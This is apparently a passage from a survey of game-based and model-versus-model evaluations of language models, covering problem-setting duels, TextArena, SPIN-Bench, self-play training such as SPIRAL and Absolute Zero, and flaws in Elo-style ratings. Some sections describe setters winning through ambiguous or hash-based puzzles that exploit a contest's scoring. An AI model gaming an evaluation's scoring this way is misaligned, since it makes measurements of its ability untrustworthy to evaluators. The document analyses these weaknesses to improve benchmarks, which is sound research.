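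A referee program picks a random whole number up to 1,000, and the teacher must write a question with that answer. In one game the number was 439. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a question asking for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. The referee then hid the number and had Claude solve its own question. Numbers with both remainders are 42 apart and include 397 and 439. The first one above 400 is therefore 439, which is prime, so the question passed. The student, Llama 3.1 405B, failed to find the answer in several attempts, so Claude won. If Claude had failed the check, the student would have won without answering.

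A teacher that guessed at random would pass the check once in 1,000 tries. Choosing the answer in advance also makes it harder to reuse a famous problem, because few have the answer 439, although a teacher could add a constant to make one fit.

Most questions were either faulty or too easy. Students answered incorrectly in fewer than 10% of MathQuiz games, and telling the models to reason step by step made no significant difference to their ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first across all seven games. Only MathQuiz and PyJail involve setting problems, though, so the overall ranking is poor evidence of how well a model sets them.

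A teacher passes the check by reaching the same answer twice, but that answer can still be wrong. Suppose a teacher has the wrong answer to 10 of its 100 questions and repeats its mistake on 4 of them when it solves them again. The check removes the other 6 but keeps those 4, and a student who solves them correctly loses. If the teacher also beats the student on 10 sound questions, 4 of its 14 wins are false. A few wrong answer keys can therefore distort the score when genuine wins are rare.

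### Newer duels in code and mathematics

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) has models set each other puzzles written as short Python functions. Each function returns true or false, and any input that makes it return true is a solution. The referee runs the function on the setter's solution first and then on the rival's. Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds, and each model set 714 puzzles. The setter's own solution failed on 28.2% of the puzzles, rivals solved 55.6%, and the remaining 16% or so won the setter a point.

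Setting puzzles was much harder than solving them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it faced, but it beat a rival with only 1.8% of the puzzles it set. Setting also depended more on how long a model reasoned. Lowering GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from highest to low reduced the share of valid puzzles it solved from 97.6% to 89.3%, but raised the share of its own puzzles that were faulty from 9.7% to 66.4%.

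In *MathDuels*, 19 entrants each wrote 30 mathematics problems for all the others to solve. Some entrants were the same model at two levels of effort. The ratings use the Elo formula but treat every attempt as a match between a solver and a problem, so a problem's rating measures its difficulty. A setter's rating is the average difficulty of its sound problems, and the overall rating gives equal weight to setting and solving. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, which the other entrants solved 62.9% of the time on average.

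The way setters wrote problems greatly affected how often solvers failed. Solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the four strongest setters wrote them in a single step, and 25.0% when the setters first planned their own instructions and then revised each problem to make it harder. The low figure in MathQuiz may therefore partly reflect how the harness prompted the teachers.

The three contests also treat faulty problems differently. The table applies each rule to the 10 problems in the earlier example.

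| Contest | Wins for the setter | Wins for the solver | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQuiz | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The Token Games | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| *MathDuels* | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These rules reward different amounts of risk. Suppose two setters write 10 problems each. The cautious setter's problems are all sound, and 1 of them beats its rival. The ambitious setter writes 6 sound problems and 4 faulty ones, and 3 of the sound ones beat its rival. MathQuiz favours the ambitious setter by 3 wins to 1. *MathDuels* does too, because it drops faulty problems and the rival fails half of the rest. In the Token Games, the ambitious setter gains 3 points but gives away 4 for its faulty problems, so it finishes behind the cautious setter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its rivals with 95 puzzles there and Gemini 3 Flash with 83, but Sonnet wrote 17 faulty puzzles and Gemini wrote 370. That difference probably explains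 much of the gap between their Elo ratings of 1238 and 725.

### What a program can check

A program can reliably judge answers that have an exact form. It can compare two numbers, recognise that two formulas are equivalent, or run code on a proposed input. Running the code also catches errors that a model may state with confidence. Grok 4.20 set a puzzle whose intended solution, negative zero, relied on 1 divided by negative zero being less than zero. That holds under a common standard for computer arithmetic, but Python raises an error for any division by zero, so the puzzle had no solution and Grok lost the round.

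The drawback is that a program applies the rules literally. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number that satisfied an encryption formula, expecting one with twelve digits, and GPT-5.5 got a draw by answering 1. In another round, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution but lost because it put formatting marks around the answer.

Organisers need people or other models to judge whether a question in ordinary English has only one meaning, whether an informal proof is sound, or which side argued better in a debate, because programs are little help with these decisions.

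### Models as referees

In ZeroSumEval's Debate game, the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each side on a fixed scale. The paper that introduced the framework, *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan et al., 2025), presents this scale as a way to minimise the judges' bias. However, the contestants included GPT-4o itself and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to the other judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did especially well, which may be because it argues well or because the judges prefer arguments that resemble their own.

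In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models set questions in mathematics and programming, answered them and graded one another against the setter's reference answer. The scores OpenAI's models gave one another were about 9 points higher than scores between its models and those of other developers. Favouritism could explain this gap, but related models could also be making the same mistakes and accepting them from each other. The procedure does not check the reference answers, so a setter's error can lower the grade of any model that answers correctly.

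In *MathDuels*, a program compares the answers, and GPT-5.4 acts as judge only if at least one solver disagrees with the setter. It then either removes the problem as ill-posed, as it did with 11 of the 570, or picks the correct answer from those submitted. In one problem, Kimi K2.5 asked how many sets of numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Kimi's own answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which sixteen models found. Without the judge's correction, all sixteen would have been marked wrong, and the problem would have looked like one of the hardest in the contest.

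GPT-5.4 was also the top solver, so it judged disputes about its own answers. To test for bias, the researchers repeated the judging of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two judges agreed on 97.5% of decisions to keep or remove a problem and on 99.4% of the answers. They chose different answers to two problems, and each judge was wrong on one of them. Any bias in favour of GPT-5.4's own answers was therefore probably small.

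*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes judging easier by requiring a critic to point to a specific fault, such as a counterexample to one step. The judges rule only on that claim. A question enters the contest only if the setter's own answer survives criticism from every other model. When the model judges were not unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided, which took about 90 hours for 352 questions. GPT-5.4, used as a stand-in for the truth, agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques from each of the eight models, although the share of questions the models answered correctly ranged from 16% to 99%. This suggests that models find errors in answers much more easily than they avoid making them.

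### Rising difficulty and leaked answers

Supporters of this format claim that the problems get harder as the models improve, and that no fixed answer key can leak into training data. Alyahya and colleagues add that copying a known problem is a poor strategy, because the rival has probably memorised it too. For example, in the Token Games, GPT-5.5 built a puzzle around the first block of Bitcoin's transaction record. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the ten-digit answer, which could have taken about four billion attempts to find by trial and error.

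Good evidence suggests that stronger models set harder problems. In one *MathDuels* analysis, at least one of the three best earlier solvers failed 27.6% of the problems set by the two newest models, compared with only 8.0% of those set by the other entrants. This analysis must have used more problems than the main run. Setters also adjust their problems during a duel, since they can see the earlier rounds. In the Token Games, rivals solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last.

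Problems keep up with the models' solving ability only if the models improve at setting problems as fast as they improve at solving them. In *MathDuels*, every solver got the same 39% of the problems right, so those problems don't help rank the models. In the Token Games, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 solved 98.9% and 97.6% of valid puzzles. The top models therefore have little room to improve at solving, and their ranking depends mostly on who sets the harder puzzles.

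The protection against leaks also applies only to new problems. Henniger and Poesia publish all their duels, which later models could train on, so the organisers need new puzzles each time. Even a new problem can prompt a memorised response. In 22 of 280 mathematics answers, Guo and colleagues found that a model had applied the standard solution of a familiar problem to a similar but different one. On a fixed benchmark of familiar problems, answers produced this way would have been marked correct.

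### Obscure and ambiguous problems

A setter can win by asking an ambiguous question. If it asks how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10, the answer is 8 or 10, depending on whether the ends count. The setter will pass ZeroSumEval's check if it interprets its own question the same way twice, and a rival that interprets it differently will lose. Writing the puzzle as code removes this problem, because the program has only one meaning. Marro and colleagues instead let critics challenge a question by showing that it has two readings with different answers.

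Setters can more easily make a puzzle hard through obscurity when it is written in code. A hash function turns an input into a fixed-length value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A setter can choose a secret word, publish its hash and ask for the word, and a rival can do little except guess. Such a puzzle is valid and very hard, but failing it shows little about the rival's reasoning. Puzzles based on hashes and ciphers had some of the lowest solve rates in the Token Games. GPT-5.4, the strongest setter, used hashing in 48.3% of its puzzles.

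This may have affected the ranking. GPT-5.4 finished 301 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which corresponds to an expected score of 85%, although GPT-5.5 does better on several standard benchmarks. GPT-5.4 wrote 2.4 times as many tokens during the tournament, so its puzzles may have been better because it worked on them for longer.

In a second test, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved 332 of the 431 that its rivals had failed to solve. This is some evidence that most of those puzzles were fair, meaning solvable without access to a secret, but it is limited because a model that picked a secret word when writing a puzzle may well pick the same word when guessing. Recalculating the ratings without the hash puzzles would show how much of GPT-5.4's lead depends on them.

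In mathematics, a problem's difficulty for models seems to depend less on technical language than on hidden structure. Seventeen models solved a topology problem full of advanced terms that GPT-5.2 wrote, but only 11 solved its two-sentence problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided figure. A question in the study by Guo and colleagues defines an obscure-looking sequence by adding up the digits of each number in base 3 and taking −1 if the total is odd and +1 if it is even. Every power of 3 is odd, so the total is odd exactly when the number is odd, and the sequence alternates between −1 and +1. That reduces the problem to a textbook series with the answer −½. Most of the models failed, which is fair evidence against them because a short solution exists.

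### Shared blind spots

Models learn from overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes. If every solver in *MathDuels* repeats the setter's error, all the answers match, GPT-5.4 never reviews them, and the problem counts in the ratings as an easy one that everyone solved. If the setter and all the solvers are wrong in different ways, GPT-5.4 has only wrong answers to choose from.

Marro and colleagues looked for mistakes that had survived criticism by comparing accepted answers to the same question. In 4.2% of pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate among leading models could mean that they make fewer mistakes or that they make the same mistakes as each other.

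Henniger and Poesia tested a narrower version of this worry and found that models were no better or worse at puzzles set by models from the same developer. The tournament's ratings also had rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.84 with five conventional benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by human experts. Such agreement with human-written questions would be unlikely if shared quirks had decided most duels. The tournament cost about $2,350, compared with $500,000 in prizes for the exam's questions.

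However, agreement between rankings can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, because that weakness would lower every score alike. The validity check makes such weaknesses harder to find, because a setter scores no points for a problem that it can't solve itself. A duel therefore leaves out almost all the problems that no current model can solve, which a test written by people can include.

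## Collections of text games, and training by self-play

A model that plays chess well can be poor at other games, as Game Arena's rankings showed, so some researchers test models on many games. *GTBench* (2024) collects ten, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice, and classifies them by whether players can see everything, whether chance plays a part and whether players move in turn or at the same time. In *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) picked nine games for which strategy guides were probably rare in the models' training data, and tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 with and without scaffolding. Neither had an online arena. Later collections opened to the public and then became a source of training data, which changes what a good score means.

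### TextArena

Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *TextArena*, a public arena that soon held 74 text games: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. They include Sudoku, Minesweeper, a small poker game and several games of negotiation and deception. Counts like this can overstate the variety. For example, nine of the 145 TextArena environments listed in *AutoHarness* (2026) are versions of the number puzzle 2048.

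Anyone can enter a model or play against one. A server matches the players and updates their ratings after every game. The organisers had evaluated 283 models this way by the time of the paper, including 64 they hosted themselves.

The ratings use TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online video games. It gives each player an estimated skill, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. A newcomer starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, so the 95% range for its skill runs from about 9 to 41. After each match, TrueSkill adjusts both numbers according to how surprising the result was, and a newcomer's estimate moves much further than that of a player with hundreds of games. Unlike the basic Elo formula, TrueSkill can handle teams and games with more than two players. Guertler and colleagues also found that it reached a reliable estimate sooner than Elo.

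All human players share one rating, called "Humanity". This gives a rough human baseline, but it depends on who plays. If half the games come from experts and half from beginners, the rating will fall between the two groups, and a model rated above it might still lose to every expert.

TextArena also gives each model a profile of ten skills, such as bluffing, persuasion and spatial thinking. The organisers tag each game with up to five skills and give each tag a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. Suppose a model is rated 30 in a poker game where bluffing has a weight of 0.6, and 20 in a negotiation game where the weight is 0.2. Its bluffing score is (0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 27.5.

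The designers set the weights by judgement, and a model that wins at poker by calculating odds gets a high bluffing score even if it never bluffs. One way to check the profiles would be to see whether model rankings are more similar across games that share a tag than across games that don't.

Some results also reflect trouble with the format. Guertler and colleagues saw reasoning models reveal their own cards or hidden roles during play. The harness can prevent some other errors, such as illegal moves. *AutoHarness* had a model write and revise code to do this, and every move was legal after four revisions in the basic version of Battleship and two in the basic version of Breakthrough.

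*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a 2025 competition run on TextArena's software, in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. Errors strongly affected the competition. The ratings were fairly easy to interpret in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops between battlefields, and in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. But in Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, a few agents made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking just by avoiding errors. The organisers have since released a fixed pool of strong agents with low error rates, so researchers can test new agents against the same opponents.

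### Longer games and more players

TextArena's ratings don't show which features of a game make it difficult. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this by arranging tasks in order of complexity, from one-player planning puzzles through tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess to Hanabi and Diplomacy. The models tested are now obsolete, but the comparisons help separate several kinds of difficulty.

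One difficulty is the number of steps. In a simple test, models read a starting position on a grid and a list of moves, then had to give the final position. GPT-4o and o1-mini made more mistakes as the list grew, while o1 made none on lists of up to 29 moves. But o1 solved only 59% of 1,280 planning puzzles, so its main problem there was probably not losing track of a long sequence. Its accuracy depended more on the total number of situations and actions in a puzzle than on the number of legal moves at each step.

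In the board games, the models faced a perfect or nearly perfect program. o1 drew 70% of its tic-tac-toe games, but no model won or drew a game of Connect Four or chess. Yao and colleagues also found that o1 chose one of the program's three best moves 83% of the time in Connect Four and 46% of the time in chess.

That fall is weaker evidence of poor planning than it looks. Connect Four offers at most seven moves, so a random player would pick one of the best three at least 43% of the time. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a random player would do so 10% of the time. Relative to chance, o1 did better at chess than at Connect Four. It would be fairer to compare the two games by how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, as the Stockfish analysis of Game Arena did.

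The effect of adding players is also uncertain. In Hanabi, o1's average score fell from 16.4 with two players to 14.2 with five, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coordinating with more partners. But DeepSeek R1's score rose from 6.0 to 13.0 and o1-mini's from 6.8 to 10.2. All but one of the published averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from five games, and a two-point difference over so few games could easily be chance. The gap between models and people is clearer, since no model reached the first quartile of 54,977 human games. But those games were recorded on a hobby website, whose users are probably keener players than most.

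In four-player Diplomacy, allowing messages seemed to hurt o1, the best planner. It finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts a model's planning. However, o1's planning may not have got worse, because its orders succeeded more often when it could negotiate, and the share of its attacks that succeeded rose from 44% to 83%. It also sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and may have captured less territory because it made peace with its neighbours.

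### Newly invented games

Most of the games in these collections are well known, and a model may have learned to play them in training. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write rulebooks for 1,000 new two-player games, and then a program to run each one. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A player scores the value of each number they claim, but if the number isn't prime, their opponent also scores the sum of its factors.

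New games have no expert players, so the researchers trained an opponent for each game by self-play. A small neural network played a million moves against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. In the test, it also simulated 100 continuations from the current position before each move.

The researchers removed games that crashed, took too long or needed too much computation. To make sure each opponent could be beaten, they saved four versions of each network during training and kept a game only if one version won more than 80% of six matches against another. The losing version became the language models' opponent. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed all the filters.

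Six matches are a weak test, because two equally good versions would pass it by luck about 22% of the time, and each game has six possible pairs of versions. So some of the surviving games may involve little skill. There can't be many such games, because a language model would win about half its matches in them, and the weaker models won less than a tenth of their matches overall.

GPT-4o won 8.9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%, compared with 31.1% for o3-mini, 32.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 36.3% for o1. Verma and colleagues conclude that these games require explicit reasoning. But the models without built-in reasoning replied with only a move number, so part of the gap may come from their having no chance to reason in writing. Researchers could measure how much by letting these models write out their reasoning before each move.

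A model can't have memorised the best moves in a newly invented game, but the new games often reuse familiar ideas. In Elemental Clash, for example, spells beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The filters also favoured games that are easy to program, and number games rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, so arithmetic skill matters more than it would have in the original mix.

Better models can write better games, so researchers could replace the collection with harder games as models improve. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 of 1,000 were kept, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe.

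### SPIRAL: training on the result of the game

Arenas are also convenient for training models, because the referee scores every game automatically and models can play an unlimited number of games. Guertler and colleagues suggested this use for TextArena. Two months later, in *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three of TextArena's games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with only three cards), and a negotiation over resources.

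In each training game, one model plays both seats. On every turn, it reads the state of the game and its role, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The training program then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to a better result than expected, and less likely to write the kind that led to a worse one. The updated model plays both seats in the next games.

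The expected result depends on the role. For every game and role, the program keeps a running average b of past rewards. After a game with reward R, it calculates

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. A is the advantage, which determines how strongly the program reinforces the text from that role.

Suppose the running average in tic-tac-toe is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. A win then gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player 1.4, because winning is harder when moving second. A draw gives the first player −0.4 and the second player 0.4. With a single average for both roles, the model would get extra credit for moving first.

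Separate averages were essential. Without them, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 steps, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

Two-player zero-sum games also avoid the private conventions that made DORA play Diplomacy badly with players it hadn't trained with. But they limit what a model can learn about negotiation, because a trade that benefits both players equally earns neither of them a reward. Training on these games therefore teaches a model to claim a larger share of the value but gives it no reason to increase the total.

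### Gains and controls

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involve games. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
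| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. The three "Base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already received further training gained 2.0 and 1.4.

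Other controls replaced the model's copy of itself with a fixed opponent. Training against a player that moved at random made the model worse. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised the model's win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, but improved its benchmark scores less than self-play did. Liu and colleagues infer that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

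The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning methods that appeared in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its mathematics solutions. This is consistent with methods carrying over from games to mathematics, but other training that encourages careful reasoning could produce the same pattern.

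Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. A three-card game can teach little mathematics, so the training more likely made the model use abilities it already had, such as writing out its steps and finishing with a clear answer.

Results in games support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its matches across six games. After self-play on three of the six, it won 59.5%. The ordinary instruction-following version of the model, without SPIRAL's training, won 57.6%. In Pig Dice, which SPIRAL never trained on, the win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, but the ordinary version also won 97.6%. The base model had probably been failing to give usable moves.

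The evidence for transfer between similar games is better. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on one game each and had them play each other. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, which also involves judging odds, while the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. But both won almost 99% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so testing against that opponent would not have shown the difference.

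### Absolute Zero: tasks checked by running code

SPIRAL can train only on games that someone has already written. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents its own tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. Given two of these, the model has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program from examples of inputs and outputs.

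Python runs each proposed program to get the correct output, then runs it again to make sure the output doesn't vary. It also blocks programs that use certain risky packages. Python then checks the model's answer to each task. If the task is to find an input, any input that produces the correct output counts.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the same model solves the task:

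reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1

reward = 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the model solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. Unlike a setter in MathQuiz, however, the proposer receives nothing for a task that the model fails in every attempt.

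As in SPIRAL, the training program calculates advantages separately for each role, which here means proposing or solving one of the three kinds of task. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points and coding scores by 5.0, although all the training tasks were about code.

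The gains from this method also depended heavily on the starting model. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written problems.

### Replications and failures in 2026

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose by 4.4 points, from 33.1 to 37.5, compared with 10.5 points in the original run. About half of the new gain came from Minerva Math alone. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, did not change, and scores on another, the AMC, fell from 50% to 45%. The new run used two processors and the original used eight, so it may have involved less training.

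Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only the result of a game also reinforces rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". In their version, GPT-4 grades the reasoning in each game. A win counts for less if the reasoning is specific to that game, and the model earns a bonus if its reasoning develops from turn to turn. With this grading, the average score reached 43.3, but some of what the model learns may come from GPT-4's judgement rather than from the results of the games.

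Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most informative controls in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new games and a second model write its own program for each game from the description. They rejected a game if the two programs gave different winners. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules and board sizes gave 336 versions.

Li and colleagues first trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B, using the same amount of text for each kind of task. They then trained some of these models further with self-play. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

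| Model | Before | Imitation on non-game problems | Imitation on SPIRAL's games | Imitation on the larger collection | Larger collection, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the gain came from imitating a larger model's reasoning. Non-game problems worked nearly as well as games for three of the four models, and much better for the fourth, Mistral-Nemo. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. It might have added more without the imitation stage, since the two may teach some of the same things.

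When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the games and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, far below where it started. The written reasoning therefore accounts for most of the transfer, since knowing good moves did not help. Variety also mattered, as the average score rose from 59.1 with four types of game to 63.5 with 23 when the number of training games stayed the same.

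SPIRAL's method of calculating advantages became unstable on the larger collection. It keeps a separate average for each role in each version of a game, and most of these hundreds of averages are unreliable because the model rarely plays any one version. Scores peaked early, then stayed well below their starting level for most of training.

Li and colleagues replace each average with a weighted average of two estimates. One is the average result of the other recent plays of the same game from the same seat. The other is a prediction based on results from all games with similar rules and sizes. If the recent plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, equal weighting gives an expected result of 0.3. On all four models, this method produced better scores than SPIRAL's on the same games.

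All these experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. They show that training on games can improve reasoning, but the effect may be much smaller on leading models, because such models have already had extensive training in reasoning.

### What a rating means after training on the arena

Suppose two models have the same TextArena rating, but only one has trained on TextArena's games. The rating predicts each model's next TextArena match equally well. It is a weaker guide to how the trained model would handle an unfamiliar game, because some of that model's skill may be specific to the games it practised. Organisers can't always tell which models have trained this way, so a rating is easier to interpret if developers disclose such training.

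An arena could measure the difference by testing each model on the three kinds of variation in Li and colleagues' collection. Some change only how a game looks, for example by using different marks or coordinates on a tic-tac-toe board. As with a mirrored chess position, a model that understands the game should play just as well. Others change the rules, for example by forbidding the centre square on the first move, and others enlarge the board. Worse play when only the marks change would show that the model had learned the format. The size of any drop under new rules would show how far its strategy depends on the original game.

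Newly invented games would be a stronger test, but training can weaken this test too. Verma and colleagues publish the process that generates their games, so a developer could use it to produce thousands more and train a model on them. The test games would still be new, but the model would have practised on many others of the same kind. To keep the games unfamiliar, organisers would have to change the kinds of game as well as the individual games.

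## What the cases share and how their rankings can mislead

A rating can mislead when a model has trained on the arena's own games. It can also mislead when the model has never seen the games, because it depends on the opponents, the harness, the budget and how close the model plays to its full ability. The table compares examples from the earlier sections.

| Case | Opponent | Budget | Referee | Main abilities tested | Does a failure point to one ability? |
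|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess in Game Arena | Every rival model | Four attempts per move | Game program | Planning, execution | Partly, through illegal moves and Stockfish's analysis |
| Poker in Game Arena | Every rival model | 60 minutes per action | Game program | Judging hidden cards and opponents | Rarely, because luck hides mistakes |
| TERMS-Bench | A fixed program | Ten rounds | Program | Negotiation | Often, because the opponent never changes |
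| Diplomacy harness | Six copies of one weak model | Play up to 1925 | Game program | Planning, negotiation, execution | Only if diaries are compared with orders |
| Among Us | Teams of other models | 50 steps | Game program | Deception, detection | Rarely, because teammates affect the result |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Rival sellers | $500 and one simulated year | Simulation | Planning, negotiation, execution | Rarely, because profits depend on rivals' prices |
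| CodeClash | One rival's program | 30 turns and $1 per round | Game program | Execution, verification | Often, because logs show whether the model tested its edits |
| The Token Games | One rival model | 14 rounds | Python | Setting and solving puzzles, verification | Often, because faulty puzzles count separately |
| TextArena | Models or people | Varies by game | Game program | Varies by game | Rarely, because designers chose the skill weights |

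A program decides the result in every case, so no judge's taste affects who wins. The cases differ more in how easily a researcher can explain a loss. This is easiest when the arena records a step that someone can check separately from the result, such as a test run in CodeClash. Henniger and Poesia also estimate each model's ability to set puzzles separately from its ability to solve them. A bank balance or a lost poker hand doesn't show what went wrong, so a researcher has to read the transcript.

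### Ratings that change when no player does

Suppose model A beats model B, B beats model C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every model wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three average 50%. Then someone enters a second copy of C, and the two copies split their games evenly.

| Model | Average before | Results against the new pool | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
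| A | 50% | 70%, 30%, 30% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 30%, 70%, 70% | 57% |
| C | 50% | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% |

B now appears to be the best model and A the worst, though no player has changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results put B about 70 points above A, which predicts that B will win 60% of their games, but B wins only 30%.

Elo goes wrong here because it assumes that strength is transitive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition. If p(A, B) is the probability that A beats B, Elo can reproduce the results only if

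log[p(A, B)/p(B, A)] + log[p(B, C)/p(C, B)] + log[p(C, A)/p(A, C)] = 0

for every three players. In the example each term is about 0.85, so the sum is 2.54.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

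The evidence for cycles among language models is weaker. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports several in board games, but each pairing was a best-of-three match. Three equally good models would form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the cycles in their Werewolf results vanished as they added games.

The pool of opponents can also affect scores when there is no cycle. In Game Arena's February poker tournament, every chip one model won came from another, so the ten models' results sum to zero. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, so the other nine averaged a profit of 10.5. Without GPT-5 mini, the nine would average zero. The scores of the models that had beaten it most heavily would fall the most, and Grok 4, which won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, is probably one of them.

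An uneven schedule has a similar effect. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game with a partly hidden map, models each played 3 to 15 matches against different mixes of opponents, so a model's points per match depend partly on which opponents it faced. Adjusting for the opponents helps, but the margins of error for the top three models still overlap.

The usual checks on a rating don't detect these problems. When Yang and colleagues resampled their CodeClash results, more than 98% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. This shows that they ran enough tournaments, but every resample contains the same eight models, so it can't show how different rivals would affect the order.

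A fixed opponent keeps newcomers from changing the scores, but it creates a different bias. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a family of specialised chess models, rated one of them at 1890 from games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The same method rated two rival models at 2001 and 2021. Those ratings imply that the new model would score 35% and 32% against the rivals, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. The weakened versions mix strong moves with deliberate mistakes, and some models are better at exploiting those mistakes than at beating each other.

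The choice of reference player matters too. He et al. added a player that moved at random to SocialGym and set its rating at 1000. The median model finished 205 points above it in hidden-role games, but only 10 points above it in simple games with a fixed table of payoffs. That small lead doesn't necessarily mean the models play the simple games badly, because the group includes rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy can beat a random player on average.

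### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates each model against a weighted mix of opponents instead of against every entrant equally. To find the weights, they imagine a game in which two players each choose a mix of models from the arena, and those models play each other. They look for an equilibrium, a mix that no other mix can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, they take the most even one.

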